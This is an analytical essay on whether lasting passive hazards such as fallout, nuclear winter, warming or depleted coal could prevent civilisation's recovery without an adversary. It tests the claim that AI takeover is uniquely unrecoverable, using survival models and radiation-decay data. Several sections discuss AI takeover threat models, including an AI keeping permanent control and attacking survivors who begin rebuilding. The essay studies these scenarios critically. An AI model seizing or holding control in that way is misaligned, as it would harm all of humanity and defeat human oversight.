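# Can long-lasting passive hazards make a catastrophe unrecoverable without an adversary?

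## What makes a catastrophe unrecoverable, and why is an adversary said to be a special case?

A global catastrophe is an event that seriously harms people worldwide, such as a large nuclear war or a severe pandemic. Researchers ask how much damage such an event would do and whether the survivors could ever rebuild. A higher death toll does not always make recovery less likely. A war that killed billions might leave enough people, tools and knowledge for industry to return within a few centuries, while a disaster that killed fewer might leave people farming or foraging for as long as the species lasts.

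Some writers on AI risk argue that an AI takeover would be harder to recover from than a war or a plague. Wars and plagues end, but an AI system that had seized control of the world would keep acting against human interests. Some damage, however, outlasts the event that caused it. Fallout stays in soil, soot can linger in the upper atmosphere, carbon dioxide builds up in the air, and burnt coal does not come back. If any of these could keep civilisation from recovering without an adversary, an AI takeover would be less of a special case than it looks.

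### What counts as never recovering

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines civilisational collapse as a large and persistent decline in the organisational, technological, economic and institutional capacities that sustain today's global civilisation. It gives no numerical threshold, so anyone measuring a collapse has to name the functions that matter and say how much restoration would be enough. Recovery means the return of industrial capacity and large-scale organisation, but not necessarily of the same states, companies or machines. Extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains, so even a disaster that killed billions would not be extinction if anyone survived.

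Much of the vocabulary for the worst outcomes comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly). An endurable risk may destroy a great deal, but people can recover from it or find ways to cope. A terminal risk either annihilates its victims or cripples them irreversibly. An existential risk is both global and terminal, which means the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". If humanity survives, the loss of potential must be permanent for the risk to count as existential. Bostrom therefore classed a world war fought with conventional weapons, and even a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade, as endurable, since humanity could eventually recover from either.

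Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in Convergence Analysis, *Are existential risks just about humanity?*). In *The precipice* (2020), he divided such catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse (a world without civilisation) and unrecoverable dystopia (a civilisation that still functions but has locked itself into a terrible form).

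In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord gave an example of each outcome that leaves people alive. In the first, a catastrophe brings down civilisation and ruins the environment so badly that nobody can ever rebuild, and humanity lives by foraging from then on. In the second, a totalitarian regime takes over the whole world and keeps everyone in "a world in chains". Ord treats both as existential catastrophes, even though nobody holds the foragers down the way the regime must hold down its subjects, so the definition does not require an adversary.

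Bostrom had also allowed for a passive cause of permanent failure in 2002. He used the word "crunch" for a future in which human life continues but never develops beyond a certain point, and the first possible cause he listed was the depletion of resources. If a cataclysm destroyed present technology, he wrote, people might be unable to rebuild it because earlier generations had already used up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals. The next cause on his list does involve an agent, a world government that uses surveillance to make revolt impossible. Bostrom thought a crunch much less probable than a sudden extinction, and he noted that surviving records of past technology could make rebuilding easier.

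### Long is not the same as permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that the duration of a collapse and its recoverability are separate properties, so a hazard that lasts ten thousand years does not by itself mean that civilisation never comes back. They say a society's capacities might stay low for generations or centuries while recovery remains possible throughout. Neither a failure to recover by a particular date nor a low estimated chance of recovery proves that the collapse is permanent. Someone who claims permanence has to explain why restoration would *remain* unavailable. That is hard to do for a passive hazard, because from an isotope's half-life or the shape of a cooling curve we can learn only how late recovery might come in the affected places.

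The claim about AI takeover is about permanence, so a fair test of it has to use the strict sense of "unrecoverable", which requires permanent loss. One objection is that this standard is too demanding. IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* raises the case of a civilisation that is crippled for millions or even billions of years and then recovers. Under the strict definition, this would not count as an existential catastrophe, which does seem odd.

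A temporary hazard can also cause a permanent loss if it outlasts the survivors. A small population that cannot rebuild is exposed to every drought, epidemic and feud, and it may die out before the hazard fades. A collapse is *effectively unrecoverable* when recovery is physically possible but humanity would probably go extinct first. That probability depends on how long the survivors must wait for the hazard to fade and on the yearly chances of recovery and extinction.

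In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves discusses whether to define existential catastrophe ex post, by how things actually turn out, or ex ante, by the prospects that humanity has lost at the time. A collapse followed by nine thousand years of subsistence farming and then extinction is unrecoverable ex post. If industry had returned in the last of those centuries, the same collapse would have been recoverable, even though the survivors' odds on the first day might have been identical. "Unrecoverable" describes the eventual outcome, while "effectively unrecoverable" describes the odds soon after the collapse. Confusing the two makes passive hazards look either much worse or much more harmless than they are.

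### The argument from the adversary

The claim that AI takeover is a special case appears in a compact form in AISafety.info's *Defeat may be irreversibly catastrophic*, part of an introductory series on AI risk. Pandemics, environmental disasters and even nuclear wars, the group argues, would probably leave part of civilisation alive to recover. An AI that took over for its own long-term purposes would keep control permanently. Humanity would face an adversary that "continues to optimize the world for its own ends", where other catastrophes strike a single blow. Call this the uniqueness claim. It rests on three premises:

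1. Catastrophes other than an AI takeover leave survivors.
2. Nothing then stops the survivors from rebuilding.
3. An AI in control of the world would stop them.

Premise 1 has decent support, at least for nuclear war. According to a Scientific American analysis of whether an AI could wipe out humanity with existing weapons, some people would survive even if the AI aimed nuclear weapons at the most fuel-dense places on the planet. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. The analysis did treat pandemics as a plausible extinction threat, but noted that a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would still spare more than 800,000, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

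Reviving a species is different from rebuilding a civilisation, though. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that evidence for one kind of harm does not establish another, since global disruption does not imply collapse and collapse does not imply extinction. Likewise, evidence that people would survive a nuclear war is not evidence that their descendants would build power stations. Premise 2 concerns this step from survival to rebuilding, which AISafety.info make in half a sentence, going from a remnant "alive to recover" to future generations who could still flourish. They hedge the remnant's survival with "probably", but do not discuss the conditions survivors would face, such as the soil, weather and available fuel.

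*Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, a companion article from the same group, gives the clearest reasons for premise 3. It responds to participants in a forecasting tournament who argued that killing nearly everyone is incredibly difficult because large populations already live in remote and harsh places. The article concedes that an AI might not bother to hunt those people down, "at least as long as they didn't start rebuilding human civilization". That condition describes what is distinctive about an adversary better than permanence does, because the survivors would be safe while they stayed weak, but their own recovery would provoke an attack.

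The rest of the companion article relies on harm that doesn't require anyone to target people. An AI whose industry kept doubling might cover the Earth's surface with infrastructure, scorch it with waste heat or capture the sun's entire output, and people would die from the side effects. An agent causes this harm and keeps causing it, but to a survivor, it resembles a worsening environmental hazard more than an enemy who watches and reacts.

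*Why an AI takeover could be very likely*, the campaign group PauseAI's version of the case, lists "A successful takeover is permanent" as a separate premise. It gives thin support for this premise, arguing that an AI in control could prevent other AIs from taking over. That addresses rival AIs, but it does not show that the winner would keep working for thousands of years or keep the same goals, and critics of the uniqueness claim dispute both points.

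### Hazards and adversaries

A *passive hazard* is a harmful condition that has no goals and does not respond to what survivors do. An *adversary* is an agent that pursues its own goals and changes its actions to defeat resistance or rebuilding.

An adversary must do more than respond to its surroundings. Sienicki and Sienicki give the example of a thermostat, which responds to temperature through a rule that may never change. What they call strategic competence requires an agent to anticipate how others will respond and to revise its plans when a first attempt fails. Here, adaptation means a change in the hazard's behaviour in response to survivors, while adjustment means a change the survivors make. Against a passive hazard, an adjustment that works keeps working. If a village finds that scraping off the topsoil makes one field safe from caesium, the same method will work on the next field,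 whereas an adversary might find a way around it.

An adversary need not be an AI. Bostrom's surveillance state and Ord's world in chains have human adversaries, who could also watch for signs of recovery and crush them. These cases challenge the idea that *AI* is unique among agents, but they don't settle what a hazard without goals could do. An AI catastrophe can also happen without an adversary. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts the usual picture, a decisive act by a superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller AI-induced disruptions weaken society's resilience until a shock triggers an unrecoverable collapse. Nobody need be in charge after such a collapse, and the survivors would face whatever physical and social conditions it had left, much as they would after a war. So the claim that AI is unique applies specifically to takeover,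 and the broader idea that AI is dangerous doesn't support it.

### Three strengths of the uniqueness claim

People who say AI takeover is uniquely unrecoverable could be making different claims, and a passive hazard counts more strongly against some of these claims than others.

- The *exclusivity claim*: only an adversary can block recovery for good.
- The *mechanism claim*: an adversary blocks recovery in a way that no passive hazard does, by reacting to attempts at it.
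- The *probability claim*: permanent non-recovery is more likely after an AI takeover than after other catastrophes.

The exclusivity claim is universal, so one counterexample refutes it. In a counterexample, people must survive the initial disaster, no agent may be suppressing them, and the hazard itself must prevent civilisation from ever returning. A society that was free to rebuild but died of an unrelated plague does not qualify. A realistic history in which contaminated land or a ruined climate outlasts the last survivors would be enough, even if it is unlikely, because the claim is about what *can* block recovery.

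No such history would refute the mechanism claim. An adversary that waits for signs of rebuilding and then acts would still be a different sort of obstacle from cold weather, even if cold weather had the same result. The mechanism claim is true, but it doesn't establish which obstacle is worse, so a defender who falls back on it alone gives up the conclusion that made the argument interesting.

The probability claim is the version that matters most for deciding what to worry about, and it is probably the fairest reading of AISafety.info, given that "probably". Here a passive counterexample counts only in proportion to its weight. Write *N* for permanent non-recovery and suppose that each collapse without a takeover leaves behind one of several conditions *i*, with probability *wᵢ*. Then

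P(*N* | collapse without takeover) = Σ *wᵢ* · P(*N* | condition *i*).

If, to use invented numbers, 2 percent of such collapses leave a hazard that always prevents recovery, and recovery fails one time in a hundred in the other 98 percent, the total chance of non-recovery is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 3 percent. Those counterexamples make the exclusivity claim false, but someone who puts the chance of non-recovery after a takeover at 90 percent has hardly any reason to change their mind about the comparison. To overturn the probability claim, passive hazards would have to be both common among collapses and very effective at preventing recovery, or the figure for takeover would have to be much lower.

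It is also easy to bias the comparison by accident. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against combining estimates that start from different events, and point out that the chance of recovery after a hazardous process begins differs from the chance of recovery after a collapse. The usual contrast between AI and nuclear war ignores this, because it compares an AI takeover, in which every defence has already failed, with all nuclear wars, including those after which civilisation never collapses. A like-for-like comparison would be between a completed takeover and a completed collapse. Nuclear war would then look worse than it does in the introductory articles, though how much worse depends on the evidence about the hazards it leaves behind.

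### Four hazards without goals

Four passive hazards are the main candidates for a counterexample, and they mostly challenge premise 2, that nothing stops survivors from rebuilding. Radioactive contamination from weapons or wrecked reactors can make land unusable for decades or longer. Nuclear winter, the cold and darkness that would follow if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun, challenges premise 2 for as long as harvests fail, and the resulting famine also threatens premise 1, that there are survivors. Warming from greenhouse gases would last much longer and could make farming harder or less dependable for many generations. The loss of easily extracted fossil fuels would deprive survivors of the energy source that the first industrial societies ran on, and those fuels would not be replenished on any timescale that matters to survivors.

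A condition on this list can obstruct recovery even if it did not cause the collapse. Ord told Fitch that it was unclear how climate change would cause immediate extinction or the collapse of civilisation. But if a war or a pandemic caused the collapse, the survivors would still have to rebuild in the warmer climate, with whatever coal remained near the surface.

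## How could a hazard that never reacts still prevent recovery?

Fallout in a field does the same harm whether the people nearby are foraging or building a blast furnace. A hazard like that could still keep civilisation from returning, in one of three ways:

- *It outlasts the survivors*, who die of something else before conditions improve.
- *It outlasts their knowledge and leftover equipment.* People live through the wait, but by the end of it the books have rotted, the machines have rusted and nobody remembers how the machines worked.
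- *It removes something that rebuilding needs*, such as a fuel, or a climate steady enough for farming.

If people were still alive, a collapse could be strictly unrecoverable only if something essential were permanently lost. This is close to Sienicki and Sienicki's definition of an irreversible collapse. A long wait, or a slow restart after it, can also prevent recovery, though less directly, by giving a small population more years to die out.

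### A simple model of the wait

The following model is only an illustration, since nobody has measured its inputs for a collapsed society. Let *W* be the waiting time, in years, before the hazard weakens enough for rebuilding to begin. Let *r* be the recovery rate, the yearly chance of regaining industry once rebuilding is possible, and *m* the extinction rate, the yearly chance that the survivors die out.

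The survivors first have to last *W* years, and their chance of doing that is exp(−*mW*). After that, either recovery or extinction will come first. Recovery comes first at time *t* if neither event has happened earlier and recovery happens then. Adding up that chance over every possible *t* gives

∫ *r* · exp(−*rt*) · exp(−*mt*) d*t* = *r*/(*r* + *m*),

so the chance that recovery comes first is just its share of the two rates. Multiplying the two parts together gives

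P(recovery) = exp(−*mW*) × *r*/(*r* + *m*).

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) had already used the exponential for the chance that humanity survives a given time, and the ratio for the chance that humans able to do science appear before extinction.

The model makes strong assumptions. It holds both rates constant, so the survivors face the same risk every year. It also assumes that the hazard blocks all rebuilding, then stops blocking it everywhere at the same time. This is too pessimistic, because real hazards fade unevenly and people in a refuge could start rebuilding early. But the model is too optimistic in treating recovery as final, because a rebuilt society could collapse again.

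Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher who has written about whether humanity would survive and recover from a collapse, used an extinction rate of 1 in 870,000 a year for her main estimate. The top row of this table gives the chance of surviving each of three waits at that rate, and the other rows use higher rates. The waits are very roughly the timescales of soot in the upper atmosphere, radioactive caesium in soil and extra carbon dioxide in the air.

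| Extinction rate per year | 10-year wait | 300-year wait | 100,000-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 | about 100% | 99.97% | 89% |
| 1 in 87,000 | 99.99% | 99.7% | 32% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 97% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 74% | practically 0 |

Humanity has good odds of surviving even a 100,000-year wait at Rodriguez's extinction rate, but would almost certainly die out over the same period if the risk were 1 in 10,000 per year. The hazard is the same in both cases, but the people living with it are more vulnerable in the second.

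In the model, a collapse is also effectively unrecoverable if humanity would probably die out before the wait ends. Ignoring the time needed to rebuild, the chance of surviving the wait falls to 50% when *W* = 0.69/*m*. That is about 600,000 years at an annual extinction rate of 1 in 870,000, about 6,900 years at 1 in 10,000, and about 690 years at 1 in 1,000. A hazard's duration is therefore of little use for judging whether humanity could recover unless the extinction rate is also known.

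### Where the extinction rate comes from

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used how long humans have already survived to estimate an upper bound on the natural extinction rate, which can't be observed directly. The genus *Homo* emerged about 2 million years ago. If its yearly extinction risk had been 1 in 870,000, it would have had about a one-in-ten chance of surviving until now. Any higher rate would make that survival even less likely, so they treat this figure as an upper bound. The true rate may be well below it.

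Applying the same test to *Homo sapiens* alone gives a bound of 1 in 87,000, which is looser because our species' record is shorter, at 200,000 years. For near certainty, we can rule out only rates that would make that record a one-in-a-million event, which gives 1 in 14,000. The drop from 89 to 32 percent in the last column of the table thus comes entirely from whether we count the survival of earlier human species as evidence about our own. There is some reason to be wary of doing so, because the genus has outlived several of its species. *Homo habilis* lasted about 700,000 years, by the figures Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite.

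A world with a new and lasting hazard is outside the historical record on which these bounds rest. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues limit their bounds to risks that have stayed constant or declined over human history, and they say that no such guarantee covers nuclear war or human-caused climate change. A collapse that returned survivors to our ancestors' numbers and technology would arguably not by itself put them outside the record, because our ancestors were also few, had simple tools and faced a changing climate.

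Our ancestors also knew how to survive in their own environments. Rodriguez retells the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of the Franklin Expedition, in which more than 100 explorers slowly died in the Arctic because they lacked the hunting techniques of the local Inuit. She thinks some survivors of a collapse would do better, since they would have subsistence farmers to learn from, survival manuals, and stocks of food and tools. But she guesses that perhaps 5 to 25 percent of the people with no experience of subsistence farming, hunting or gathering would manage to meet their basic needs while they learned. The first decades could therefore be much more dangerous than the long-run average.

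The number of survivors matters too, because a small population is vulnerable to threats that a larger one could withstand. *With a Whimper* (Spears and Geruso, 2023) makes this point in arguing that low birth rates endanger the long-term future. Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. She puts the smallest population that could repopulate the Earth far lower, at between 100 and 1,000 people, so most of the danger she sees comes from failed harvests and bad luck, with inbreeding a lesser problem.

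If the population recovers quickly, that danger passes quickly. In the interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Rodriguez calculated that a population cut by 90 percent would regain its former size in about 100 years at the fastest growth ever recorded, or in about 240 years at the pace of early farming societies. *Population After a Catastrophe*, by a researcher at the charity-research group CEARCH, argues, however, that attitudes favouring small families would largely endure and that the population would probably never return to present levels. Gustav Alexandrie, summarising a chapter written with Maya Eden, notes that the usual long-run case for prioritising extinction over other catastrophes relies on the population partly recovering from those other catastrophes.

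A passive hazard such as poor soil or unreliable rain limits how many people the land can feed, which keeps the population small and the extinction rate high for as long as the hazard lasts. The model leaves out this link because it treats *W* and *m* as separate inputs. A hazard bad enough to stop all rebuilding for 100,000 years would presumably also make life more dangerous than it was for healthy hunter-gatherers, so the 89 percent figure combines a terrible environment with a healthy population. The 0.005 percent figure is odd for a different reason, because it assumes a very fragile population that never grows or finds a better place to live in 100,000 years.

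### Scattered groups and a shared hazard

Humanity can have a low risk of extinction even if every community is very likely to die out, provided that the communities fail independently. Rodriguez illustrated this with deliberately pessimistic numbers in her work on whether a collapse would lead directly to extinction. Suppose a catastrophe leaves 8 million people in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group independently has a 99 percent chance of dying out. The chance that all of them die out is then 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000.

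This result depends nearly entirely on the number of groups. If the same 8 million people were in 80 groups, each still 99 percent likely to die out, the chance of extinction would be 45 percent. With 8 groups of a million, it would be 92 percent. Rodriguez finds it implausible that a group of a million people would be that likely to die out, which seems right. But a passive hazard can reduce the number of independent groups without changing the number of people. If the only refuge were one corner of Australia, 800 villages there might share the same droughts, epidemics and wars. Rodriguez allows that a single shock could then threaten everyone, though she thinks survivors are very unlikely to end up so concentrated.

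A hazard that covers the whole world causes a further problem, because it can worsen the odds of every group at once. Rodriguez says that her sum underestimates the chance of extinction to the extent that the groups' fates are correlated, and she gives nuclear winter as an example of something that would affect all of them. An invented case gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose there is an even chance that the hazard turns out harsh, so that each group dies out with probability 99.9 percent, or milder, so that the figure is 98.1 percent. Each group's overall chance of dying out is still 99 percent. But the chance that all 800 die out is now

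½ × 0.999⁸⁰⁰ + ½ × 0.981⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 22 percent,

up from 1 in 3,000, and practically all of it comes from the harsh case. If every group shared exactly the same fate, the answer would be 99 percent.

Rodriguez replies that no realistic catastrophe has uniform effects. Some places would be less cold or less contaminated than others, some groups would contain more farmers, and some would just be lucky. Her calculation also leaves out resettlement, which would help because one successful group could spread into land where others had failed. These are good reasons to expect some people to survive the first generation, the period she was asking about. They are weaker when survivors must wait thousands of years, because a refuge has to stay safe for that whole time.

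### How quickly could people rebuild?

The other half of the model needs a recovery rate. Rodriguez estimated recovery times in a draft written between October 2019 and April 2020 and posted in 2022. It comes with a warning that it is incomplete, out of date and likely to be substantially wrong in parts. She had since come to think permanent stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because of the risk of extreme, long-lasting warming.

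Farming arose independently in several places soon after the last glacial period ended, so Rodriguez expected it to return within years wherever the climate allowed. Industry is harder to judge because it has arisen only once, in Britain. Some historians think Rome or Song-dynasty China came close to industrializing, while others think Britain had a rare combination of coal, high wages, colonies and a culture of invention. Rodriguez imagined re-running history many times. She estimated that industry would take an average of about 10,000 years to follow farming if it appeared as early as it actually did in half of those runs, and about 90,000 years if it did so in only a tenth.

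She then asked how much faster a second attempt would go, and assigned a multiplier to each thing that might help or hinder it:

- natural resources and leftover equipment, 0.5 to 1.5 (partly a judgement about how much coal is left);
- surviving knowledge, 1.1 to 2;
- faster population growth, 1.1 to 3;
- surviving institutions and values, 5 to 10;
- a possible cultural aversion to technology, 0.9 to 1.

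Multiplying these factors gives a speed-up of roughly 3 to 90 times. Dividing the 10,000 years by this speed-up gives her best case of 100 to 3,700 years, and dividing the 90,000 years gives her pessimistic case of 1,000 to 33,000 years.

Finally, she compared these times with the natural extinction rate. Her results match the ratio *r*/(*r* + *m*), with *r* equal to one divided by the average recovery time:

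| Time to recover | Chance of recovery if extinction risk is 1 in 870,000 a year | Chance if it is 1 in 14,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100–3,700 years (best case) | 99.6–99.99% | 81–99% |
| 1,000–33,000 years (pessimistic) | 97–99.9% | 32–93% |
| About 10,000 years (farming returns quickly, no other speed-up) | 99% | 58% |
| About 300,000 years (everything takes as long as the first time) | 74% | 4.5% |

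Her headline figure, a 97 to 99.99 percent chance of recovery, covers both cases in the middle column. It leaves out any waiting time and uses a natural extinction rate for people who may be living with an unnatural hazard. The right-hand column shows that the choice of rate matters a lot. A population with an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 could have only about a one-in-three chance of recovering in the pessimistic case, even with no hazard to wait out.

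The multiplier for institutions is also suspect. It is by far the largest, and Rodriguez calls it very speculative. She argues that religions, legal ideas and political customs often last for millennia while tools become obsolete, and that people who already understood the scientific method would get through their Middle Ages much faster. She may be right, but setting this one multiplier to 1 lengthens the slow end of the pessimistic case from 33,000 years to about 165,000. The chance of recovery then falls to 84 percent at the lower extinction rate and to 8 percent at the higher one.

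Some people think she was much too cautious. A commenter on the draft argued that recovery would take about 200 years even from hunting and gathering, because the slow part the first time was inventing things, and survivors would have diagrams, wreckage and the knowledge that aeroplanes are possible. Rodriguez sounded more optimistic in the 2021 interview, where she put recovery at "a couple of thousands of years at the longest".

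### What decays during the wait

All of these speed-ups assume that people can start rebuilding while there is still something to build on. A lasting hazard undermines that assumption.

Useful leftovers would decay at very different speeds. Rodriguez estimates that petrol would go off after about five years and diesel after about ten. Wooden buildings might last for decades, skyscrapers for less than a century and reinforced concrete for several hundred years. Books could disintegrate within years in a humid climate but might last for centuries in a very dry one. She counted about 80,000 libraries in countries that have extremely dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. These numbers are rough. In the interview that Wiblin and Harris published, she said she had just searched the web for how long different materials take to degrade. Her figures for metal range from decades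 in the interview to thousands of years in the draft. Part of that gap may come from her distinction between things that still work and things that people can still recognise. A seized engine is no use for transport, but someone could take it apart and learn from it.

Some leftover objects would save survivors a great deal of time. According to Rodriguez, the first precise metal screw threads took 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement. A survivor who found one long lead screw in a workshop could use it to cut many more.

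Writing can outlast paper if people keep copying it. Wiblin gave the example of ancient India, where damp destroyed most written records and the surviving works are ones people thought worth copying repeatedly by hand. A community that is short of food will copy less, and it may not choose to copy chemistry textbooks. A working printing press would make copying much faster and easier, so it is one of the more valuable things to get running early.

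Practical skill is harder to store than factual knowledge. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) applies the distinction between knowing *that* and knowing *how* to the stores of knowledge that people might leave for their descendants. Later people may not understand such a store, and would then have to work out its meaning before they could use it. Rodriguez came across a Cold War case in which spies obtained the designs for a missile technology, but their country still could not reproduce it. A working example isn't always enough either. Roman concrete buildings stood for centuries, but by her account people did not recover the technique until the early nineteenth century.

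Small groups can also lose skills they already have. Rodriguez reports Henrich's explanation that most pupils end up a little worse than their teacher. In a large population, a few pupils surpass the teacher, so the skill survives or improves. In a small one, there may be no such pupil, and the best practitioner in each generation is worse than the one before. The inhabitants of the Torres Islands in Vanuatu lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes in this or a similar way, and were stranded. A hazard that keeps communities small and isolated would create these conditions.

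The recovery rate depends on how long survivors have had to wait. After 10 years, most of the equipment would still be there, along with many of the people who ran it. After 300 years, survivors would have the sturdier ruins, the driest libraries and whatever their ancestors had copied and taught. After 100,000 years, it would be safest to assume that they had nothing useful left and to drop Rodriguez's speed-up.

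If a population waits 100,000 years and then takes 90,000 years to recover, the slower of her two unaided recovery times, the model gives it about an 81 percent chance of recovery (0.89 × 0.91) at an extinction rate of 1 in 870,000. Losing everything humanity had learned about industry would therefore lower the chance by fewer than ten percentage points compared with surviving the wait alone, because a robust population has time to learn it all again. At a rate of 1 in 14,000, the chance of recovery is about 0.01 percent, but most of the loss occurs during the wait, which only about 0.08 percent of such populations would survive.

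### When something essential is gone

If a hazard permanently removes something industry cannot do without, *r* is zero and so is the chance of recovery, whatever the values of *W* and *m*. People might survive for a million years and never rebuild. This is the simplest counterexample to the claim that only an adversary can block recovery for good, and it doesn't require guessing an extinction rate.

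But this requires the loss to be total. A shortage that only slows rebuilding lowers *r* without eliminating it, and extinction becomes likelier than recovery only when *r* falls below *m*. At Rodriguez's extinction rate, the shortage would have to stretch the average recovery time beyond 870,000 years. Lengthening her most pessimistic recovery time tenfold, to 330,000 years, would still leave a 72 percent chance of recovery. At the higher extinction rate of 1 in 14,000, however, the same shortage would cut that chance to about 4 percent.

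Blanco and colleagues offer some evidence that the resources available after a collapse matter more than how long a civilisation stays dormant. They simulated ten possible futures over 1,000 years. A simulated civilisation collapses when it runs out of resources or suffers a random disaster, lies dormant for a fixed number of years, and then restarts with a fraction of its original resources. In the seven futures that always collapsed, they varied the dormant period from 5 to 100 years and the restored fraction from 10 to 80 percent. The restored fraction and how fast people used up resources generally had the largest effects on how much of the time civilisation was active, while the length of the dormant period had a more gradual effect.

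I would not lean on this very far — the result is partly built in.

The simulation counts a civilisation as active whenever its resource stock is above zero. Blanco and colleagues chose the inputs to fit their scenarios instead of measuring them. Every dormant period ends in a restart, so no civilisation in the simulation can permanently fail to recover.

A hazard could bring the recovery rate to zero only if survivors had no workable substitute for what they lost. Survivors who lack one fuel may burn another, and those who cannot farm one region may move to the next. Showing that a collapse was permanent would require ruling out every workable alternative, in every refuge, for as long as people remained alive to try.

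## How long does radioactive contamination keep land from being used?

Of the four hazards, contaminated land has the longest record of direct measurement. Scientists have monitored the soil around Chernobyl for forty years and around Fukushima for fifteen, and the first nuclear test took place in 1945. Fresh bomb fallout can kill within days but loses most of its radioactivity in two weeks. A few isotopes remain in the soil for centuries, giving off much weaker radiation.

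### Half-life and dose

An isotope is a variant of a chemical element, and a radioactive isotope gives off radiation as its atoms break down, or decay. Its half-life is the time in which half of its atoms decay. A quarter remain after two half-lives and about a thousandth after ten. Given equal numbers of atoms, an isotope with a shorter half-life is more radioactive but runs out sooner. The plutonium-239 in the ground near Chernobyl has a half-life of about 24,000 years and will outlast any plausible collapse. But atom for atom it is about 800 times less radioactive than caesium-137, and it mainly harms people who inhale or swallow it.

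Dose is the amount of radiation a body receives. The rad is an older unit of absorbed energy, and 100 rads make one gray. The sievert is a unit that adjusts the absorbed dose for biological harm. For gamma rays, the main danger from fallout on the ground, 1 rad is about 10 millisieverts (mSv).

The same dose does more damage if it arrives quickly. Pittock, Ackerman and colleagues (1986), in *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War*, put a lethal dose at about 450 rads within 48 hours, or 600 rads over several weeks. The UN's scientific committee on radiation, UNSCEAR, estimates that people receive an average of 3.0 mSv a year from natural sources such as radon gas and cosmic rays, with a range of 1 to 14 mSv. A lethal two-day dose is about 1,500 years of average natural radiation.

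### From one hour to two weeks

When a nuclear weapon explodes near the ground, the fireball sucks up soil, and radioactive vapour condenses on the grains. Glasstone and Dolan (1977), in *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, use "early fallout" for whatever lands within the first day. Finer particles come down over weeks or years as "delayed fallout". They are thinly spread, and they are much weaker because most of their radioactivity has decayed in the air.

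A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the ground, as the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs did, produces very little early fallout. According to FEMA's *Planning Guidance for Response to a Nuclear Detonation*, radiation at ground zero in both cities stayed dangerously high for about one day, and a lower-level hot zone lasted about five days.

Glasstone and Dolan give a rule for how quickly early fallout weakens: for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion, the dose rate falls tenfold. If a field gives 1,000 rads an hour one hour after the explosion, the rule predicts:

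| Time since the explosion | Dose rate |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1,000 rads an hour |
| 7 hours | 100 rads an hour |
| 49 hours (about two days) | 10 rads an hour |
| 343 hours (about two weeks) | 1 rad an hour |

The dose rate from fallout is proportional to *t*^(−1.2), where *t* is the time since the explosion, so it falls about tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time. Fallout doesn't have a single half-life because it is a mixture of more than 300 isotopes. The short-lived ones give off most of the radiation at first but soon decay, leaving a mixture that decays more slowly.

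The rule is accurate to within about 25 percent for two weeks and to within a factor of two for about six months. After that the dose rate falls faster than the rule predicts, until long-lived caesium makes up most of what is left and the decline slows. The rule also assumes a fixed amount of fallout, so it would no longer hold if a second explosion upwind added more or rain washed more particles out of the sky.

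Two weeks in shelter isn't long enough everywhere, either. By the same rule, someone who left after two weeks and spent the next two weeks in that field would receive about 200 more rads, compared with about 2 in a field that started at 10 rads an hour.

### Why caesium can take 300 years

Caesium-137 and strontium-90 cause most of the long-term contamination of farmland. Both have half-lives of about 30 years, so the fraction left after *t* years is (½)^(*t*/30). About 40 percent of the caesium-137 that fell in 1986 still remains.

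If a field's caesium contamination starts at *C* times the acceptable level, and only decay reduces it, the field stays closed for 30 × log₂*C* years. The table compares caesium with two shorter-lived isotopes: iodine-131, the main early danger after a reactor accident, and cobalt-60, the isotope a "cobalt bomb" would spread.

| Starting level | Iodine-131 (half-life 8 days) | Cobalt-60 (5.3 years) | Caesium-137 (30 years) |
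|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the acceptable level | 8 days | 5 years | 30 years |
| 10 times | 27 days | 18 years | 100 years |
| 100 times | 53 days | 35 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 times | 80 days | 53 years | 300 years |

The commonly cited wait of 300 years therefore applies to land where contamination starts at a thousand times the limit. Humanity would probably survive those 300 years even at the highest extinction rate considered earlier.

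Farmers can also shorten the time that contaminated land is unusable. Plants take up caesium by the same mechanism as potassium, and strontium by the same mechanism as calcium. Potassium fertiliser therefore reduces the caesium in a crop and lime reduces the strontium, as the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2022) explains. People made lime long before they had industry, but survivors might lack radiation detectors, without which they could not tell which fields needed treatment.

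### Chernobyl and Fukushima

The Chernobyl accident contaminated about 125,000 square kilometres of Belarus, Ukraine and Russia with radioactive caesium, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency, but people left a much smaller area. World Nuclear News' *Chernobyl* puts the exclusion zone, which has been largely uninhabited since 1986, at 4,200 square kilometres, and a neighbouring zone at 2,000. The authorities ordered resettlement from the second zone but never completely closed it, and thousands of people still live there.

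The Independent's *Chernobyl farmland found fit for farming decades after nuclear disaster* reports a study that found some abandoned fields in the resettlement zone fit for agriculture, with doses to farm workers well below Ukraine's safety threshold. Radioactive decay and erosion of the surface soil had both helped reduce the contamination.

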